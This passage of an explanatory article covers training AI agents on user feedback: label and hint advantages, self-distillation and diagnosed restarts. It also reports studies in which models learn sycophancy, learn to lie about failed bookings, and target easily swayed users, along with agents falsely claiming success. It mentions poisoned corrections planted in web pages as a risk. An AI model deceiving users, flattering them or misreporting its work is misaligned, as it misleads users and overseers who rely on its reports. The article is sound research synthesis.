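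### Labels, hints and both together

Wang and colleagues recommend using the label and the hint together, because nearly every reaction yields a label while only some contain a correction. The combined advantage is

$$
A_t = w_{\text{label}}\, r + w_{\text{hint}} \log\frac{p_t^{\text{hint}}}{p_t^{\text{no hint}}}
$$

Both weights default to 1. In the holiday example, the label subtracts 1 from every token's advantage, so "add" gets −3.30, "I'll" gets −0.82 and the file name gets −0.88. Training now pushes every token in the reply downward, "add" by far the most. After a "bad" label, a token's combined advantage is positive only if the hint makes the token more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. A token that already had a probability above 37% can't meet that condition.

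Two sets of experiments compared the three methods. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues used the simulated student with the homework and a simulated teacher who wanted specific, friendly comments. The language model used to simulate them also scored how well the agent's first answers suited the user, and the agent's score before training was 0.17. In the revised paper, three users share one model, and the measure is instead the number of sessions until the agent meets a preference three times in a row.

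| Training signal | Score after 8 updates (March) | Score after 16 updates (March) | Sessions needed (revised paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.25 | 0.23 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 | 10.3 |

Combining hints and labels worked best in both comparisons, but the order of the other two methods reversed. In March, hints alone scored far higher than labels alone after 16 updates. In the revised paper, hints alone did worse, taking about twice as many sessions as labels alone.

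The most likely reason is that the March table compares the methods by number of updates and the later one by number of sessions. At 16 samples per update, 16 updates take 256 samples. Almost every reaction provides a sample for training on labels. If only one reaction in three contained a usable correction, a rate invented for this example, training on hints alone would need 768 reactions. A comparison after equal numbers of updates doesn't account for the extra reactions.

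This can't be the whole explanation, because labels alone also did much better in the revised paper. In March they had barely moved the score after 16 updates. The later tests added a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading. Longer replies largely satisfy that preference, and labels alone can teach an agent to write them. The method for using hints also changed. It now limits how far a hint can move each token, which makes training steadier but may slow it down. No experiment tested these explanations separately.

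In the March results, labels and hints each raised the score by 0.08 on their own after eight updates, but together they raised it by 0.59. The two signals may reinforce each other, since labels supply early updates and hints make them more precise. But the results come from one small model and two simulated users, so chance could also account for much of the difference.

The tests also favored hints in other ways. The simulated users had instructions to ask for changes in short, general phrases whenever they were dissatisfied, whereas real users often just close the window. A general request, such as one for friendlier comments, also applies to almost every later reply, while feedback about one shop's March invoices applies to very few. The agent had only 4 billion parameters, and its users mostly cared about style. The results are good evidence that an agent can adapt to a stated preference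 within a few dozen sessions, but much weaker evidence that hints help it correct a faulty step in a long task.

### Learning from error messages and real conversations

Corrections can also come from sources other than users. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the same idea to code and mathematics, where a failed attempt often produces an error message or a written evaluation. Its method, SDPO, gives this text to the current model and uses the model's new probabilities as the training target. It needs neither a stronger teacher nor a separate reward model. The paper reports that the method works better with stronger models, which makes sense because the model has to understand the error message to act as its own teacher.

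SDPO reduces a measure called the reverse KL divergence between the model without the feedback and the model with it. This is closely related to the token advantages above. If we average the advantage over all the tokens that the model might write at one position, we get

$$
\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s + f)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)
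$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is the model with the feedback in view. The average is zero when the feedback changes nothing and negative otherwise, so training reduces the divergence by making the model write what it would have written with the feedback in view.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that these methods minimize a difference from the teacher and don't optimize the reward directly. Suppose an error message says that a variable is missing, and the model responds by inventing a value for it. Training would then make the agent more likely to invent the value from the start, even if the program still gave the wrong answer. A pass-or-fail label on a new attempt would catch this, so the label is worth keeping even when written feedback is available.

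Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave out the separate hint. They show the model the user's next message unedited and compare the token probabilities before and after. Wrong tokens get large advantages when the message is a relevant correction, but when it is irrelevant or nonsensical, the advantages are close to zero and the model barely changes. No judge has to decide which messages count as corrections, which removes one source of error, but the method relies on the model to interpret the message.

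Buening and colleagues also trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with language models. Their method improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following without making other abilities worse. This partly answers the objection that OpenClaw-RL's users were simulated. But the tests measured general improvement in chat, not how often the method penalized the right words. They provide even less evidence about agents that make dozens of tool calls between two user messages.

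In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a model uses the user's follow-up message to revise an unsatisfactory answer into a complete corrected one. This gives training an example of what to write as well as what to avoid. A second method in the paper scores answers with a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account. This could help with short complaints such as "not like that", which are hard to interpret without knowing what the user has liked before.

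### Training on feedback without turning it into a number

The methods described so far convert a comment into numbers at some point. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind OmegaPRM, tried to avoid this in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. In their example, one response is correct but redundant and another is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite corrections.

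Their method puts the feedback in front of the instruction and trains the model to reproduce the response that received it. The model thus learns which kinds of response attract which kinds of comment. When someone later uses it, the software puts the desired comment first, for example that the code is "functionally correct, efficient, and compact". In the ideal case, the probability of a response $y$ to an instruction $x$ with comment $c$ is

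$$
\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)
$$

The first factor is how often the original model gives the response, and the second is how likely the response is to receive that comment. Suppose the shop agent chooses between three ways of handling the sales report, and we ask for the one that the owner would praise:

| Option | Original probability | Chance of praise | Probability when asked for praise |
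|---|---|---|---|
| Move the end date | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| Correct the comparison | 30% | 90% | 71% |
| Ask the owner | 10% | 50% | 13% |

After this first stage, the model generates responses conditioned on positive comments, receives new feedback on those responses and trains again. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat GRPO and a standard method that trains only on the better responses.

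This approach changes the credit assignment problem without solving it. Training doesn't make a correct sentence in a criticized response less likely, because the model learns it as part of a response that deserves that criticism. But training still treats the response as a whole, so nothing indicates which sentence the criticism referred to. The experiments used single responses. In a long agent run, the model would have to learn from many examples that complaints about invoices usually occur when a shared date was edited.

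### Diagnosing a failure and trying again

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine written feedback with restarts in *R3L*, a training method that uses the agent's own diagnosis to choose where to start again:

1. The agent makes four ordinary attempts at a task.
2. After each attempt, the same model reads the record and the environment's feedback. It writes down what went wrong, how to improve, and the step at which the problem began.
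3. If the attempt was not fully successful, the agent restarts from that step with the written advice in view.
4. Training uses the new steps together with the original beginning but removes the advice, so that the agent learns to act correctly without it.
5. The steps before the restart get no update, because the old and new attempts share them.

In the shop run, a correct diagnosis would identify step 6, so steps 1 to 5 would get no penalty. The later steps would still share a penalty, including the sensible steps 7, 9 and 10. The method also gives extra weight to successful attempts, because failures can otherwise dominate the updates on hard tasks.

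Shi and colleagues removed each part in turn to see how much it contributed. The table gives the average reward of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of science experiments in a text-based world.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| R3L, shared steps also updated | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.378 |
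| R3L, no diagnosis or restarts | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.371 |
| R3L, no extra weight for successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.373 |

Protecting the steps before the diagnosed error had the smallest effect, 0.014 or less on each benchmark. Differences that small could be chance, since GRPO's reward on ALFWorld was 0.780 in a separate test of group sizes, 0.060 higher than in the main results, with the same model and number of attempts. So most of R3L's benefit seems to come from producing more successful runs and learning more from them, not from protecting correct steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, which already succeeded often, the improvement over GRPO on ALFWorld shrank from 0.208 to 0.015.

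The model's diagnoses improved during training. On samples of failed runs, Shi and colleagues compared the step the model named with a reference label and counted the answer as correct if it was at most one step off.

| Model and benchmark | Correct early in training | Correct late in training | Successful retries after a correct diagnosis | Successful retries after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
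| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 57% | 76% | 85% | 43% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 45% | 60% | 51% | 14% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, ScienceWorld | 36% | 61% | 76% | 29% |

The last two columns are from late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that an accurate diagnosis causes the retry to succeed. It probably helps, but simple mistakes are likely to be easier both to diagnose and to fix, which would produce the same pattern. The 43% on ALFWorld also shows that a retry can succeed from the wrong place. If the agent restarts too early, it may still avoid the mistake, but training penalizes correct steps from the first attempt. If it restarts too late and recovers anyway, the mistake is among the protected steps, so training doesn't penalize it.

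Restarting partway also saved work. On ALFWorld, the smaller model needed 75 turns per training sample, compared with 114 for GRPO, and trained on about half as many tokens. With the total number of attempts fixed, more retries per failed attempt lowered the reward, from 0.928 with one retry to 0.913 with two and 0.896 with four.

R3L needs an environment that the developer can restore and a reward that a program can compute, so it is hard to use on live requests, as other restart methods are. Shi and colleagues tested it only on tasks with verifiable results. They note that its reliability on matters of taste, such as creative writing, is still an open question.

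### What richer feedback costs

A judge that scores every step has many more chances to be wrong than a program that checks one result. OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to score a step positively if a tool returns a result without an error. That rule is reasonable for catching broken commands, but it also rewards a search that runs and finds nothing useful, or an edit that saves successfully but ruins the invoices. If an agent can earn good scores from tool calls that always work, training may teach it to make more of them.

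A larger judge doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues replaced a judge with 4 billion parameters by one with 8 billion, the average number of sessions the agent needed fell only from 12.5 to 12.3. The simulated users stated their wishes openly, though, so a better judge had little more to detect. Judges also use computing power. In the tests with simulated users, two of the system's eight graphics processors ran the judge and its calculations.

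Hints can make training unstable because a log-probability has no lower limit. If a hint makes one token a thousand times less likely, that token gets an advantage of −6.9, while a thumbs-down gives every token −1. A few such tokens can dominate an update. OpenClaw-RL's later version therefore limits each log-probability difference to between −1 and +1 in the personal tests and between −2 and +2 in the general ones. Without a limit, responses grew steadily longer, and by the end of training half were cut off at the maximum length, compared with a fifth with the limit.

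The later version also asks the judge for three hints, compares the model's four most likely tokens with and without each hint, and keeps the hint with the most overlap. This avoids hints that would pull the model toward text it would almost never write. It probably also favors small corrections, although a badly mistaken agent may need a large one.

Written corrections give a hostile user more influence than a thumbs-down does, because the user can specify a replacement behavior as well as make the agent less likely to repeat what it did. A customer could tell a travel-booking agent, "You should have changed the booking without asking a manager," and this correction would make the agent more likely to skip approval. Buening and colleagues found some protection against irrelevant messages, but it wouldn't help here because the correction is relevant and easy to follow.

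OpenClaw-RL looks for corrections in tool outputs as well as in users' replies, so someone who writes a web page could try to plant a malicious correction in it. If several people share the model, one person's correction affects everyone else's agent. The OpenClaw-RL paper lists misleading and malicious corrections as an unsolved problem and calls for stronger filtering of the training data. It also warns that a model trained on one person's conversations may retain private information, which makes the model a target for attackers.

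## When a thumbs-up rewards an error

These methods can look for the failed step only if someone knows that the run failed. Suppose the shop owner had checked only the sales report and clicked thumbs-up. With an expected reward of 0.4, as in the earlier example, every step would have received an advantage of +0.6, including the bad edit in step 6. Nobody would have searched for the mistake, because the log would have listed the run as a success. This is worse than a lucky run, in which the agent repairs its mistake and the result really is good.

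Unlike random labeling mistakes, a shared tendency to approve of one particular error pushes training in the wrong direction. Suppose a booking tool fails, and the agent either admits it or tells the customer that the booking went through. If a share $b$ of customers click thumbs-up after a message and the rest click thumbs-down, the average label for that message is

$$
\mathbb{E}[r] = b - (1-b) = 2b - 1
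$$

If 10% approve of the admission and 80% approve of the false claim, their average rewards are −0.8 and +0.6. If the agent uses both messages equally often, the baseline is −0.1, so the average advantage is −0.7 for the admission and +0.7 for the false claim. With correct labels, both messages would get −1, because neither customer has a booking.

Better credit assignment would make this problem worse. The two runs contain the same failed tool call and differ only in the closing message. A method that compares them would correctly identify the false claim as the reason for the thumbs-up, and would reinforce that claim more precisely.

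### Approval of agreeable answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case of training on users' approval. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI still considers this signal useful in many cases, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers. So a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer has no faults, even though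 a thumbs-down can be decent evidence that it has one.

Before the launch, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results included thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, so the trial was unlikely to expose a bias in such feedback. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, 2025. The problem was clear two days later, and on April 28 the company began to restore the previous version.

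This account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no separate results for each change.

Meta's experience shows in more detail what a model can learn from thumbs-ups. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give a response a thumbs-up, and found several biases:

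| Pattern in the users' data | Effect on the predictor |
|---|---|
| Users skipped clarifying questions and reacted to the final answer | It favored long answers over clarifying questions |
| Users often clicked at the end of a chat | It rewarded flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" |
| The share of thumbs-ups varied between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests | It could recognize the kind of chat instead of judging the response |
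| Earlier turns contained signs that the user was pleased or annoyed | It relied on those signs too much and on the latest response too little |

Before the edit in step 6 of the shop run, the agent could have asked whether anything else used the end date. Because of the bias against questions, a predictor like Meta's would probably have scored that question below a confident fix.

The team also had a failed release, version 12. A reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, above the usual 50–65%. But in a week-long trial with real users, a measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model scored too highly. That reward model was trained on annotators' comparisons, so the failure is not a direct test of training on thumbs-ups.

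Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and now use them as an additional score for ranking responses. Existing models write several candidates, and the next version trains on the highest-scoring one. This is safer because ranking can only choose among responses that the models already write, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually teach a model to write text that exploits the predictor's mistakes.

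Later versions again increased engagement, but the team had also set a limit on reward-model win rates and changed its training data. No trial compared ranking with direct optimization while keeping everything else the same. Engagement also differs from correctness, so the results don't show whether ranking reduces errors.

Developers therefore commonly use thumbs data as one signal among several, though little controlled evidence supports the practice. OpenAI was already combining several rewards when its update went wrong, so the weight given to each one matters. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good, which would add a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

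### Better help with lower ratings

Users may also give lower ratings to help that improves their work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 people each wrote two business documents with an AI assistant. For the first document, about half, chosen at random, used an assistant that asked about the goal, the reader and the structure before drafting. The others used an ordinary chat assistant.

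| First document | Effect of the planning questions |
|---|---|
| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 4 | +0.09 |
| Helpfulness of the AI, from 1 to 5 | −0.34 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 5 | −0.25 |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | +0.75 |
| Average time | 28 minutes instead of 16 |

Everyone wrote the second document with the ordinary assistant. People who had previously answered the planning questions still wrote slightly better documents (by 0.07 points) and gave the AI clearer instructions. If a developer had trained the assistant on the helpfulness ratings, it would probably have learned to stop asking planning questions.

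The lower ratings were not necessarily mistaken, because the questions took effort and a gain of 0.09 points may not be worth 12 minutes. The experiment also did not collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback or train a model. A language model scored the quality, and its agreement with human raters was moderate (0.456, where 1 is perfect), although the human raters found a larger benefit, 0.44 points, in the 107 documents they rated. Kewenig and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Still, the study shows that ratings of an assistant can fall while the quality of the resulting work rises, so a developer who cares about the work should measure its quality separately.

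### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested directly what happens when a model trains on approval that users give for the wrong reasons. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the equivalent of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and KTO used those labels to update the model. The experiments drew on about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

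| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| A booking with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks |
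| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and similar training had the same effect on larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. In the booking task, the user couldn't see the tool calls. Besides lying, the model learned to carry on as if the error hadn't happened, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

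In another version of the therapy chats, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The sensible feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the model could tell the two groups' conversations apart. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

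Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added examples from safety training, which had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data, but improved scores on the standard tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

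The users in these experiments were language models told to give flawed feedback, and the researchers call their setup for harmful advice unrealistic. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds simulated users much more sycophantic than real ones. Such experiments may therefore overstate how easily a model can win approval with a bad answer.

A newer experiment partly reproduces the result. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

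When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model again learned to adjust its verdicts accordingly. It told at least 96% of posters who asked for validation that they weren't in the wrong, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others. When users didn't say what they wanted, the model became more lenient with everyone. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the share of at-fault posters it excused by 3 to 4 percentage points.

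Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rate at which the model excused posters at fault rose by 11 points when they had asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they had made no request. The model could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but it had lowered its threshold for siding with posters. Real products are probably closer to the case with no request, because users seldom say they want validation. Clicks from users who want validation can then make answers worse for people who want the truth.

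### False reports of success

An agent's final message strongly influences a user's label because it is often all the user reads. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way has no reason to click thumbs-down until the money fails to arrive.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often this could happen in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

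| Kind of task | Failed runs | Failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

Suppose customers gave a thumbs-up to every real success and every false claim in the airline tasks. There were 1,404 successes and about 177 false claims, so 11% of all thumbs-ups would go to failed runs. That share seems modest, but nearly half of all failures would receive a reward.

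False reports are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. In one conversation from the same collection, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code to the wrong place and reported "Done". The tests were real, so even a user who asked for evidence might have been satisfied.

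Some of the false claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files, so the 37% is not a failure rate. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) link false reports to missed errors more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files with planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

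No one had told these agents to deceive anyone or pressured them to hide a problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which does put agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota during an email clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported deleting all the eligible messages.

Users catch some of agents' false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the failures that users reported involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The 10.3% excludes misstatements that users never noticed.

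These studies show how often agents already produce false reports that training on users' approval could reinforce, but none shows that such training caused them.

### Checking the result and the steps

When a program checks the final state, as in ThinkingBox, a confident but false claim of success gets no reward. An honest admission of failure gets none either, so a developer who wants honest reports has to score the message separately.

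Letting users check the result themselves may also help. False claims were rare in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could inspect the state independently. Advani considers this promising but cautions that one setting can't establish the cause, since the telecom tasks differed from the rest in other ways.

Seeing the steps could help a rater notice that a tool returned an error before the agent claimed success, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Advani gave five judge models the full records and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 with any prompt, because the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, but it would be risky to use as a reward because an agent could learn to avoid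 the words it associates with false successes.

Checking each claim against the record works better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which lists the claims in a report and looks for evidence for each one. They compared it with simply asking the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% | 79% |
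| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

Yang and colleagues tested the detector but didn't train an agent with it as a reward. The detector would still miss 13% of the bad claims, and training could make the claims it misses more common, much as the filter in the booking experiment led to subtler manipulation.

### Asking for the label later

A developer can also wait to ask for feedback until the user has seen the consequences. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

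*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster version of this idea, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging. In one task, a chatbot advised a customer who couldn't see the products' features. The customer's real benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet their needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

When the chatbot was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the rater learned how the purchase had turned out before rating, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. Letting the rater learn the outcome first also worked better than immediate feedback for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

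A language model playing the customer produced the training labels, each of which compared two conversations instead of giving one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study, in which people made better choices with the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it. The tasks were short consultations, so the method remains untested on long agent runs, where the simulation would have to predict the effects of many actions.

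Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulation but makes the error harder to locate. If the shop's developer asked for a rating after the March invoices had gone out, the owner would know something was wrong. By then the agent might have finished a dozen other jobs in the same code, and the thumbs-down could apply to any of them.
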